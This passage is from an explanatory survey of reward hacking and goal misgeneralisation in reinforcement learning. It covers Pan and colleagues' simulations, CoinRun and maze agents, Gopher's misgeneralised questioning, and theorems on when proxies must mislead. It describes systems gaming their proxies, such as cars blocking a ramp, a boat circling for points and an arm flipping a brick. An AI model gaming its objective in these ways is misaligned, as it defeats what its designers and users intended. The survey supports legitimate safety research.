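In Cabrejas Egea and colleagues' simulated junction, rewarding average speed gave the shortest waits of any reward they tried. The most important difference from the ramp is probably what the policy controls. A signal controller can only choose which road gets the green light. If it holds the side roads on red, more cars arrive there and stop, and each one lowers the average speed. The side roads at this junction carry substantial traffic, so letting those cars go eventually raises the reward. The merging policy controls the car itself, and the highway cars greatly outnumber those on the ramp, so holding the ramp back forever reduces the reward only slightly.

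The two studies also used speed to replace different measures. In the junction study, it replaced measures such as stopped time, which ignore creeping cars. In the ramp study, it replaced commute time, which already counted them.

Another explanation is that Cabrejas Egea and colleagues reported only the best of ten controllers for each reward, which would probably have excluded any that had learned to neglect a side road. Pan and colleagues did not select their results this way, because they wanted to see the failures.

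So to judge a proxy, an engineer needs to know its formula, whether the system can do anything that raises the proxy but damages the intended objective, and how much the proxy penalises that damage.

Checking the proxy against ordinary behaviour doesn't reveal this flaw. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reports that when the self-driving cars imitate human drivers, higher mean speed goes with shorter commutes. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so data on their driving contain almost no examples in which higher mean speed doesn't go with shorter commutes. Pan and colleagues instead measured the correlation in policies from early and late in training, and found that it was negative for this flaw. It was positive in most of their other cases, and some of those flaws still did harm.

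### Disagreements about the intended objective

The insulin policy learned to minimise a medical measure of risk, but Pan and colleagues scored it on the expected cost of treatment for a patient who struggles to pay. Larger networks reduced the risk further but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues put an emergency visit for low blood sugar at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so avoiding one visit saves enough to buy about 4,200 units. The larger networks' treatment still cost more overall, which implies that they used more than 4,200 extra units for each visit they prevented.

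Many patients and doctors would call that treatment better and the "flawed" reward the right one. Laidlaw and colleagues swapped the two rewards, training on one that prioritises saving money and scoring the result on health. Their version is a more convincing example of harm. The original experiment still shows that a policy can do better on one objective and worse on another, but whether this is misalignment depends on whose objective counts.

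The epidemic case has a similar problem. With no penalty for politically unpopular rules, the larger network tightened the rules much earlier than the smaller one. This kept intensive-care use low and the rules looser on average, which would be a success for both health and the economy. It counts as a failure only because the intended objective penalises strict rules when the public sees few signs of infection. That penalty is reasonable, but some governments would accept the unpopularity. The car on the ramp is a better test of misspecification, because hardly anyone would defend an outcome in which the car never finishes its journey.

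### Flaws that did no harm

The clearest case of a harmless flaw is what Pan and colleagues call a "pacifist run". They rewarded the Riverraid plane for staying alive and shooting as little as possible, then scored it on the game's own points, which players earn largely by destroying enemies. Larger networks still got higher game scores despite this seemingly serious mistake, because they steered better and survived much longer, and the plane also earns points for passing checkpoints. However, some policies found a bug that holds the plane still at the start of the level, where it can survive without shooting.

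The other Riverraid flaw, too little weight on smooth movement, is harder to classify. Pan and colleagues count it as harmless, apparently because the intended score did not fall with larger networks. But with longer training, the intended score first rose and then fell. A flaw that looks harmless in one test of capability may therefore cause harm in another.

### Changing only the reward

Most of Pan and colleagues' comparisons are between networks of different sizes trained on the same flawed reward. Laidlaw and colleagues tested the reward's effect more directly by changing only the reward and keeping the simulation and training method fixed. They did this in three of Pan and colleagues' simulations, with five training runs for each reward. The table gives the median score on the intended objective. The scores are negative because they count penalties, so a score nearer zero is better.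 The baseline policies imitate ordinary practice, such as human driving.

| Simulation | Baseline | Trained on the flawed reward | Trained on the intended reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Insulin, scored on health (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |

On the ramp, training on mean speed produced a result about 25 times worse than the baseline of imitating human drivers, while training on commute time produced a result less than half as bad as the baseline's. The training method could therefore learn to merge well, so the failure came from the reward rather than a lack of skill. Laidlaw and colleagues also avoided the losses by keeping the policy close to the baseline during training.

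Later studies have used these simulations to test remedies, and the failures have recurred whenever the flawed reward was left unchanged. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025), the self-driving cars again blocked the ramp, and the insulin policy again saved money in ways that harmed health. The epidemic policy kept strict rules in place even when infections were low. Training in all three simulations started from a policy that already imitated ordinary practice, but this did not prevent the failures.

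It did prevent one in a much simpler simulation, where a robot waters tomatoes on a small grid. The flawed reward also increases when the robot stands at a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered. The robot exploited this flaw only when training started from random settings.

### Mistakes that nobody planted

Researchers chose the flaws in these experiments, so the results cannot show how often designers make such mistakes by accident. Two older cases show that such accidents do happen.

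OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a policy trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, and the researchers had assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. Instead, the boat circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored on average 20% more than human players.

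In the other case, a simulated robot arm had to stack one Lego brick on another. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, gave it partial rewards, including one for grasping the brick. They judged a grasp by the brick's height above the table, reasoning that a brick three centimetres up must be in the gripper. But an early version measured the height from the wrong point on the brick, which Krakovna and colleagues identify as the bottom face, so the arm could earn the reward by flipping the brick over.

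Popov and colleagues found two other failures while designing the reward. In one, the arm learned a grip that was no use for stacking. In the other, it held the brick without ever stacking it, because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. These were ordinary design errors, and the researchers could fix them because they watched what the arm did. Their final policies stacked the brick in 95.5% of 1,000 trials.

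By 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 examples of systems that satisfied an objective without achieving what its designers wanted. The list cannot give a failure rate, because nobody counted the reward functions that worked. Estimating one requires asking many designers to write rewards for known objectives, as Booth and colleagues did with 30 experts and a toy world.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, ran a similar experiment with the language model Gemini 3 in the traffic, epidemic and insulin simulations. They gave it a description based on the intended reward's code, probably more detailed than a person could provide, and asked it to write a reward function. They then compared how the two reward functions ranked 500 simulated runs, using the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which is 1 when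 the rankings agree completely.

The model's rewards scored 1.00 when the intended objective was only to maximise mean speed, but 0.17 when it also included safe distances between cars. For insulin, they scored 0.84 on an objective covering cost and the risk of death, but only 0.21 on one covering health risks more broadly. Each score is an average of only three attempts by one model. Still, the detailed description of the broader insulin objective seems to have helped very little, since the model scored 0.16 with no description.

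## Experiments in which the objective was correct and the wrong goal was learned

The car that stopped on the ramp scored well on its written objective, so the reward was at fault. In another group of experiments, the reward is correct, and the policy that behaves badly also scores badly. Researchers train an agent (a policy that plays a game or moves around a simulated world) in situations where two goals call for the same behaviour. They then test it in situations where the goals conflict.

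### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play it, giving 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. They used about 100,000 computer-generated levels so that the agent could not rely on memorised routes, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random places the agent could reach. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

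The reward function was correct throughout, but in every training level, running to the right earned the same 10 points as looking for the coin, so the reward did not favour either behaviour.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels (roughly 2,000), the agent missed far fewer coins in testing. Larger shares helped more. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training method and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to find them throughout the level. In this game, relatively few situations that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy greatly improve what the agent learns. However, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves that ordinary training can still produce an agent that pursues the proxy if such situations are rare. Later experiments have tested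 how much variety is enough.

An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes bump into it, so Langosco and colleagues measured how often the agent would miss an invisible coin. Even the agent trained only with the coin at the end missed a visible coin less often than that, so the coin did have some influence on it. In Shah and colleagues' replication, the agent earned almost the same reward whether the coin was visible or not. Their network had a memory, which the original lacked, and either this or the training method could explain the difference. Bengio and colleagues, who use the coin to explain goal misgeneralisation, write that the agent "ignored the coin", which is true of the replication but a little too strong for the original.

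### Cheese, gems and keys

Langosco and colleagues also trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze. During training the cheese was always in the top right corner, and when they later moved it, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese anywhere in a region around the corner, and made the region larger in steps. The agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, even though by then the cheese was usually not in the corner. So the mazes needed more variety than CoinRun did to stop agents from relying on location.

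Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied one of these agents in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). It had trained with the cheese somewhere in a five-by-five region. They tested it in about 5,000 mazes where the route to the cheese and the route to the corner split, and it reached the cheese in about 71% of them. Using only three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the fork, they could predict with 82% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese. It was more likely to do so when the straight-line distance to the cheese was short, even after they allowed for the number of steps needed to walk there. "Go to the corner" is therefore a poor summary of this agent's behaviour.

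In a second maze, the agent was rewarded for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a random place. At test time, the maze contained a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the way. Both "yellow" and "line" were consistent with the training reward, so whether the agent made a mistake depends on which goal the designers wanted. Langosco and colleagues call the behaviour goal misgeneralisation only if the agent was meant to collect lines.

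This test also had a flaw. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found that the software shrinks each picture before the agent receives it, which erased the line about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. The agent therefore often went to the gem when its picture contained no red line.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek rebuilt the maze so that both objects were always visible, and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random starting settings and the random levels they met. Most still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but when the line was green, many preferred the line. This seems to be because of how computers store colour. An agent receives separate numbers for red, green and blue light. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line from either the red numbers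 or the green ones, and which it learns to use is a matter of chance. An agent that relies on the red numbers has trouble seeing a green line, which makes the gem the obvious target, while one that relies on the green numbers can see both.

This explains much of the behaviour but not all of it. An agent's choice between a green and a red line explained 56% of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red numbers are useful. They expected these agents to agree, but the agents split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, and the researchers could not explain why.

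The last of Langosco and colleagues' games has keys and chests. Opening a chest uses up one key and is the only way to earn a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key could open a chest and picking up keys as fast as possible was a good plan. In testing there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, but the agent went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of its own keys, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

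### Two parts of an agent, two proxies

The agents in these games have two parts. The *critic* estimates how much reward the agent will receive from its current position onward, and the *actor* chooses the moves. During training, when a move turns out better than the critic estimated, the actor becomes more likely to repeat it. After training, the actor chooses moves without using the critic's estimate.

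Langosco and colleagues examined both the actor and the critic in CoinRun. They compared the critic's value estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference, so the critic had apparently learned to value the end wall.

If the actor, like the critic, had learned "reach the wall", the agent would stop there even when it could go further. The researchers tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through and kept moving right every time, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. "Move right" therefore describes the actor better than "reach the wall", and neither is "get the coin". The coin's slight influence on the agent's behaviour presumably comes from the actor.

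An engineer who inspected only the critic would have wrongly predicted where the agent would go. Langosco and colleagues point out that a critic could also learn the right values while the actor still pursues something else.

### Partners, shields and trees

In most of these games, the experimenters move an object between training and testing. Shah and colleagues looked for cases where something else changes, such as which other agents are present or how long the game lasts.

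Their agent that followed a misleading partner from one penalty to the next could observe the reward it had just received, so in principle it could have detected the penalties and started exploring for itself. But training had never given it a reason to stop following its partner. Its developers, a different team, had also trained it to predict where the partner was. This did not reward following, but it may have made following easier to learn, so the experiment is not a perfectly clean case of training on one correct objective.

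A second agent moves around a small grid with five monsters, gaining a point for each apple it collects and losing one each time a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which are worth no points but destroy a monster on contact. Shah and colleagues trained the agent on 25-step games, in which monsters are nearly always present, and tested it on 200-step games. In the longer games it often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields, so it gathered fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step games. It did shift somewhat towards apples once the monsters were gone, and training on 100-step games was enough to remove the problem.

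The third case has no separate training phase. An agent earns a point for each tree it cuts down on a grid that holds at most ten, and it keeps learning the whole time. With *n* trees standing, the chance that a new one appears at each step is

0.3 × log(1 + *n*)/log(11),

with a minimum of one in a million. An agent that keeps nine trees standing can cut one about every three and a half steps. If it keeps only one standing, it must wait about twelve steps for each new tree, and if it cuts them all down, it must wait about a million.

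At first the agent moved at random and cut down few trees, so there were always plenty left, and getting better at cutting always raised its reward. It improved until it had cut down nearly every tree, and its reward fell almost to zero and stayed there for a long time. The agent's own skill caused this distribution shift. It eventually learned to leave the last six or so trees standing. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum chance of regrowth to zero, the trees died out and the agent never recovered.

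### A language model that asked for the value of 6

Shah and colleagues also found a case that involved no rewards. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples in which a computer evaluates expressions such as *x* + *y* − 3. They introduced the examples with a sentence explaining that the computer asks for the values of unknown variables and gives the answer once it knows them all. Every example had exactly two unknowns, and the computer asked for each value before answering.

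Gopher handled problems with one or three unknowns well, but it also asked a question when there were none. Given 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" and answered 8 only after the user typed 6. Gopher could do the sum, so this was not a failure of arithmetic. The rule "ask at least one question before answering" fits all ten examples as well as "ask for whatever is missing" does, though it does not fit the introductory sentence.

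*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) discusses goal misgeneralisation alongside a related effect in language models, "emergent misalignment", in which further training on one narrow subject makes a model behave badly on many others. The generalisation is unintended in both cases. But when the narrow training consists of harmful advice, it trains the model to behave badly, so the written objective can't be called correct.

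### Why correct feedback leaves the goal open

An example without any neural network shows how this can happen when every piece of feedback is right. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learns to book flights by watching Alice. She dislikes stops most, then night flights, and she prefers to pay less. Suppose her score for a flight is

−cost − 5 × stops − 3 (if at night).

The assistant looks for any set of weights that predicts her choices, and happens to find

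+cost − 5 × stops + 2 (if at night).

The first three flights below make up one of the two choices Shah and colleagues use for training. The last two are an invented test.

| Flight | Alice's score | Assistant's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training: cost 7, no stops, night | **−10** | **9** |
| Training: cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Training: cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| Test: cost 4, no stops, day | **−4** | 4 |
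| Test: cost 8, no stops, night | −11 | **10** |

The assistant agrees with Alice on both training choices. But neither choice included two non-stop flights, so they didn't show how she felt about price or night travel when stops were not an issue. When offered two non-stop flights, the assistant books the expensive night flight. More examples of the same kind would not help, however accurately the assistant recorded them.

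*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes the same difficulty for a system that learns to say whether computer code is correct. Even if every training label is right, the system may learn to predict what a human engineer would say. Its answers would then differ from the correct ones only on code that engineers would misjudge.

### Two definitions

These examples rely on a researcher watching an agent and judging what its goal is. Langosco et al. and Shah et al. each tried to replace that judgement with a definition.

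Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path, written τ. One is that the path comes from an "agent" pursuing some goal *R*. The other is that it comes from a "device" *d* that follows a fixed rule without any goal. Since nobody knows which goal or which rule, they average over all of them, with a weight η for how plausible each was beforehand:

*p*(τ, agent) = Σ *p*(τ | *R*) η(*R*)

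*p*(τ, device) = Σ *p*(τ | *d*) η(*d*)

Goal misgeneralisation has occurred if the system gets low reward in the new situation and the path it takes is, on average, more probable under the agent explanation (that it is pursuing a goal) than under the device explanation (that it is mapping inputs to outputs without pursuing a goal).

The experiment used a grid of 20 by 20 squares, where a goal is any square the agent might be heading for. A device detects only the kind of square directly in front of it. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

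| Path | As an agent | As a device | Probability of agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal in its usual place, path leads there | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, path leads to the old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved, path wanders at random | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, path leads to the new place | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

If these are natural logarithms, the path in the second row is about eight million times as probable for an agent as for a device. The definition correctly separates the wrong goal from lost skill. But the researchers made the paths themselves, by taking the shortest route to a chosen square or by moving at random, and the behaviour of trained agents is usually less tidy. The result also depends on how capable a device is allowed to be. A device that could see the whole grid might follow the rule "go up and right", which would explain the second path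 without a goal. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that useful weights are hard to choose and that the sums soon become impossible to compute in larger worlds, and they did not apply the formula to CoinRun.

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation without using probabilities. A model is *capable* of a task in some setting if it would do the task well after a suitable prompt or little extra training compared with learning from scratch. Its behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if it already does that task well without such help. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when, in the new setting, the model is capable of the intended goal but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. This definition applies to any learning system, including Gopher, while Langosco and colleagues' definition covers only reinforcement learning.

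The more important difference is that Shah and colleagues require the system to be capable of the *intended* goal. In the yellow-gem maze, an agent that walks purposefully to the gem when it should have found the line has misgeneralised its goal by Langosco and colleagues' definition. By Shah and colleagues' definition, the agent must also have been able to reach the line. When the shrunken picture contained no line, no amount of tuning would have let the agent find it by sight, so those trials look more like capability failures. Shah and colleagues' condition seems better because it separates systems that need a different goal from those that need better perception. It also takes more work to check, since someone has to do the tuning, and Shah and colleagues settled for obvious capabilities in their own examples.

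Neither definition specifies how bad the result must be. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that Langosco and colleagues do not formally define low reward and that Shah and colleagues set no formal reference value. In practice, Shah and colleagues used two very different standards. They compared the shield collector with an agent trained on the longer games, which showed only that the collector could have done better. They compared the partner-follower with a random policy, and it did much worse.

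Other researchers have used the term more loosely. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) applies it to a policy that gets stuck when the goal or the lava in its small world moves, which sounds more like lost skill. Lost skill and a wrong goal can also be hard to separate inside a system. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) accepts this distinction as a sensible description of behaviour, but points out that an agent that sets its own targets must judge whether it can reach them. That judgement is a skill, and when it fails, the agent may pursue the wrong target.

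### Is "goal" the right word?

Researchers have long known that machine-learning systems pick up misleading patterns. For example, a classifier trained on photographs of wolves in snow may label any animal in snow a wolf. Shah and colleagues count this as goal misgeneralisation too, with "detect snow" as the goal. A sceptic might call it an ordinary failure to generalise and say that describing it in terms of a goal adds nothing. Some readers raised similar objections to the other examples. They argued that the partner-follower had no chance to learn that its environment had changed, that the tree-cutter did eventually learn to spare the trees, and that Gopher was continuing a pattern.

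Shah and colleagues agree that these are failures to generalise, but argue that competent failures deserve their own name because they can do more damage, as with the partner-follower. Langosco and colleagues add that such failures have distinct causes, since they occur only when the system learns robust skills and a proxy for the objective fits the training situations.

The reply justifies separating competent failures from incompetent ones, but it doesn't show that "goal" is the best description of each competent failure. For the CoinRun agent, "it runs right and jumps over things" predicts as much as "its goal is the end of the level", and the test with the permeable wall showed that the second description was inaccurate. For Gopher, "it copies the format of the examples" is an equally good description. A goal is a more useful description when an agent reaches the same outcome by different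 means, as the partner-follower did when it found its way through unfamiliar landscapes.

Mini and colleagues also looked inside the cheese-seeking network and found that 11 of the 128 channels (grids of numbers) at one stage tracked the position of the cheese. When they replaced those numbers with ones from a maze with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the numbers came from a maze with the cheese in the same place. By changing just one of 32,768 numbers, they could often send the mouse to a spot they chose. The network therefore contained something like a movable target. But it responded only partly to the edits, and without them it still went sometimes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. By Shah and colleagues' standard, its behaviour across all the mazes was not clearly consistent with either goal.

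In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested the idea on a larger scale. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, some on one object and others on two in succession. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first.

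If an agent has something like stable preferences, it should be possible to give each object a score *s* such that

probability of choosing A over B = 1/(1 + e^−(*s*(A) − *s*(B))).

An object that scores two points more than another, for example, should be chosen about 88% of the time. Training did not require the agents' choices to fit such scores, because they never had to choose between two rewarded objects. An agent could easily have preferred crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses, and then no set of scores would fit. Brown and Young calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the more popular object in the rest, and they were right in 89.73% of cases. Describing these agents as having preferences is useful because 24 scores summarise the results of 276 different choices.

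### Which goal an agent learns

Many goals fit any set of training levels. The post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* lists several for the shield collector, including "collect shields and apples", "collect shields only while there are monsters" and "collect exactly five shields, then apples". It speculates that training tends to find the simplest goal that works, because a simpler policy fixes fewer of the network's parameters, so more settings of the network produce it. The post reports no experiment, and a reader suggested that the order in which an agent learns things might matter more.

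In Brown and Young's experiments, agents still favoured features of the first object after a second stage of training on a new one. If the two objects shared a feature, such as colour, that feature became more attractive, and the new shape became less attractive than it would otherwise have been. Swapping the order of the two stages could change an agent's final preferences considerably. Across all the agents, however, a statistical model that ignored the order predicted their choices almost as well as one that included it.

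Brown and Young also found that shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues saw in the yellow-gem maze. Together with Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results, this suggests that agents have no general preference for shape or colour, and that their preference depends on details such as the pictures and the colours available. Brown and Young used the same kind of network for every agent and ran each training sequence only once, so any single agent's preference could be due to chance.

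Still, the outcomes were partly predictable. Brown and Young fitted a model with 57 adjustable numbers to agents trained on one object, and the model then predicted the choices of agents trained on two. Under the model, training on one object in effect makes others attractive to the extent that the network treats them as similar. An engineer with such a model could estimate an agent's behaviour before testing it, at least in a maze with a few coloured shapes.

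### How the examples came about

These experiments don't show how common the problem is. Langosco and colleagues altered existing games so that a proxy would fit the training levels perfectly or almost perfectly. Shah and colleagues write that they deliberately designed many of their examples, which therefore provide little information about how likely the failure is in practice. Only the agent that followed its partner and the doubtful case of InstructGPT arose without such design.

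Some of the designed examples took a lot of work. In early versions of the shield game, the agent ran away from the monsters, so the researchers made the monsters faster. They also dropped several ideas. For instance, they suspected that a language model that had learned to summarise news might invent facts when it summarised essays that contained none. It sometimes did, but its behaviour was too erratic to count as pursuing a wrong goal. One of the researchers agreed at the time that systems in strange circumstances did not usually fail competently, but expected this to change as systems became more capable.

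To get a proper estimate, Shah and colleagues suggest listing the features that stay fixed in training, varying them one at a time, and counting how many changes lead to a wrong goal. The count would also have to include repeated training runs, because the random seed alone can affect which goal an agent learns. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, changing only the seed, and one of them both kept its skill and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A developer who trains a single system cannot tell from its training score whether it has learned the wrong goal.

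## What can be proved about imperfect objectives and new situations

A proof applies to every system that meets its assumptions, including systems nobody has built yet, whereas an experiment shows how one system behaved in one game or simulator. How useful a proof is depends on how realistic its assumptions are.

### Leaving something out

Amodei and colleagues argued in 2016 that a system will sacrifice whatever its objective omits. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out conditions under which this must happen. They describe the world by *L* attributes that people care about, and give the system a written objective that depends on fewer than *L* of them. People always prefer more of each attribute, but resources are limited, so more of one can require less of another. A state *s* lists the level of every attribute, and *U*(*s*) is the state's value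 to people. A state is possible only if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where *C* rises with every attribute, and attribute *i* cannot fall below a minimum *b*ᵢ.

If the machine settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from its objective ends up at its minimum. Otherwise the machine could lower that attribute further, use the freed resources to raise one that the objective includes, and score higher.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The value to people is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The written objective includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. The table adds invented starting values and a minimum of zero for each attribute.

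| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Written objective | Value to people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.7 | 3.7 | 6 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Best for people | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Best for the written objective | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The written score rises at every stage, while the value to people rises and then falls below where it started. A designer who checked only the first three stages would think the objective was good.

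The minimum of zero limits the damage here, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the conditions under which the damage is unlimited. Suppose that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it impossible or undesirable. Formally, the set of states with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and *U*(*s*) ≥ *u* is compact (closed and bounded) for every *u*. Then, for any level *u*, however bad, optimising the proxy eventually brings the value to people down to *u* or lower, as long as some omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every proxy that omits an attribute and every method of optimising it.

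A two-attribute example shows what the condition requires. Let revenue *r* and well-being *w* share a budget, *r* + *w* ≤ 10. If *U* = *r* + *w*, trading a unit of one for a unit of the other leaves *U* unchanged, so the condition fails and the machine does no harm. Now suppose each attribute has diminishing returns, with *U* = −*e*^(−*r*) − *e*^(−*w*). Moving from *r* = *w* = 5 to *r* = 15 and *w* = −5 lowers *U* from about −0.01 to −148, and the loss could be much larger if the minimum for *w* were lower.

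The theorem also assumes that the machine optimises the proxy until it is as high as possible, whereas real training usually stops earlier. Omitted attributes also don't always compete with those the proxy includes. In Pan and colleagues' Riverraid experiment, a plane that learned to survive longer also earned more game points, which its reward didn't include.

Relaxing the assumptions suggests some remedies. If the recommender had to leave diversity and well-being at 6, it would stop at the second row of the table, with a value of 19.5. Alternatively, the designer could revise the objective at intervals, each time including the attributes that bring the most value per unit of resources. Here, that value is 1/(2*s*ᵢ), so the objective should start with revenue and engagement, and optimisation should stop once all four attributes reach 5. The guarantee requires the machine to change the world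 slowly between revisions and never waste resources. If it might waste resources, the only choice that is safe in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

### Proxies that never mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether a proxy can be so good that improving it never makes things worse. Let *J*₁(π) be the average total that a policy π earns on the intended objective, and *J*₂(π) its average total on the proxy. The two objectives are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ with

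*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′),

which means that they rank this pair in opposite orders.

The paper's example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is safe as long as the robot simply picks a set of rooms, because the kitchen is never worth more than a room the proxy rewards. Rewarding all three rooms equally can be safe even when their values differ. It is safe if they are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, but not if they are worth 1, 1.5 and 3, because the kitchen alone is then worth more than the other two together.

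This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Using the proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, we can compare a robot that cleans only the kitchen with one that rolls a die each day, cleans the whole house on a six and otherwise does nothing.

| Policy | Intended objective | Proxy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kitchen every day | 1 | 0 |
| Whole house on a six | 0.5 | 0.33 |

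The proxy gives a higher score to the robot that does nothing five days out of six. Skalse and colleagues proved that a proxy and the true objective nearly always rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, which makes them hackable. Over the set of all policies, the only exceptions are when the two objectives rank every policy identically or when one of them gives every policy the same score.

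The die illustrates a simple version of the proof. Suppose two objectives never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders. They then share a best policy and a worst one. Under each objective, any other policy is worth the same as some lottery between those two. The lottery's chance of selecting the best policy is α under the intended objective and β under the proxy. If α and β differed, a lottery with a chance halfway between them would beat the policy on one objective and lose to it on the other, which contradicts the assumption. So α must equal β for every policy, and the two rankings are identical. For the kitchen robot, α is 1/3 and β is 0, so the halfway lottery has a 1/6 chance of cleaning the house.

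This version of the argument needs policies that can make one random choice and stick to the result. Skalse and colleagues used a harder argument for policies that choose afresh at each step. It covers any set of policies that allows small increases and decreases in every action's probability.

Considering only good policies doesn't solve the problem. A robot that always cleans the attic and bedroom scores 2 on both the proxy and the intended objective. One that always cleans the bedroom and kitchen, and cleans the attic 99% of the time, scores 1.99 on the proxy but 2.99 on the intended objective. The proxy therefore ranks the first robot higher, although the owner would prefer the second.

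Two objectives can be hackable even if training never finds a harmful policy, so the theorem is less alarming than it sounds. The definition also counts policies that do badly on the proxy but very well on the intended objective, even if training is unlikely to find them. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change in the process.

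Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a definition closer to what worries engineers. It applies only to proxies that correlate with the intended objective under some reference policy, such as ordinary human driving. Hacking occurs if the best policy for the proxy does worse on the intended objective than the reference policy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe this definition as less strict than the one from Skalse and colleagues. The car that stopped on the ramp did far worse than human drivers, so its behaviour would count as hacking under this definition too, provided that stopping is the best policy for mean speed.

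Skalse and colleagues also found an exception to their theorem. They argued that for any finite list of policies, every objective has a useful proxy that differs from it and never misleads. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in this result, which holds only if the policies are varied enough. For example, if the policies differ only in how often they clean the attic, any reward must rank more cleaning higher, rank it lower, or score all the policies the same. The only useful reward with a different ranking from the objective is then one that ranks the policies backwards. The exception rarely applies to neural networks that output a probability for each action, because training can adjust those probabilities by tiny amounts.

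### Small errors in a learned reward

Engineers often train a *reward model* to predict people's judgements instead of writing a formula for the reward, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Skalse and colleagues conclude that such learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and recommend testing the resulting policy before deployment. A reward model that is accurate on average can still be hacked, because training a policy changes which situations come up.

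Suppose engineers train a reward model on human driving, and its only error is that it overrates a car stopped on a clear ramp by 10 points. Such stops make up one in a thousand moments in the data, so the average error is only 0.01 points. If the correct reward per moment is 5 points for normal driving and 0 for stopping on the ramp, the model gives 5 for driving and 10 for stopping. A policy trained on the model will stop on the ramp and stay there, so the error is now 10 points at every moment, a thousand times the average in the data.

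A standard inequality puts a limit on this effect. Let *w* be how many times more often the policy meets a situation than the training data does. Then

average error under the policy ≤ √(mean squared error in the data) × √(mean of *w*² in the data).

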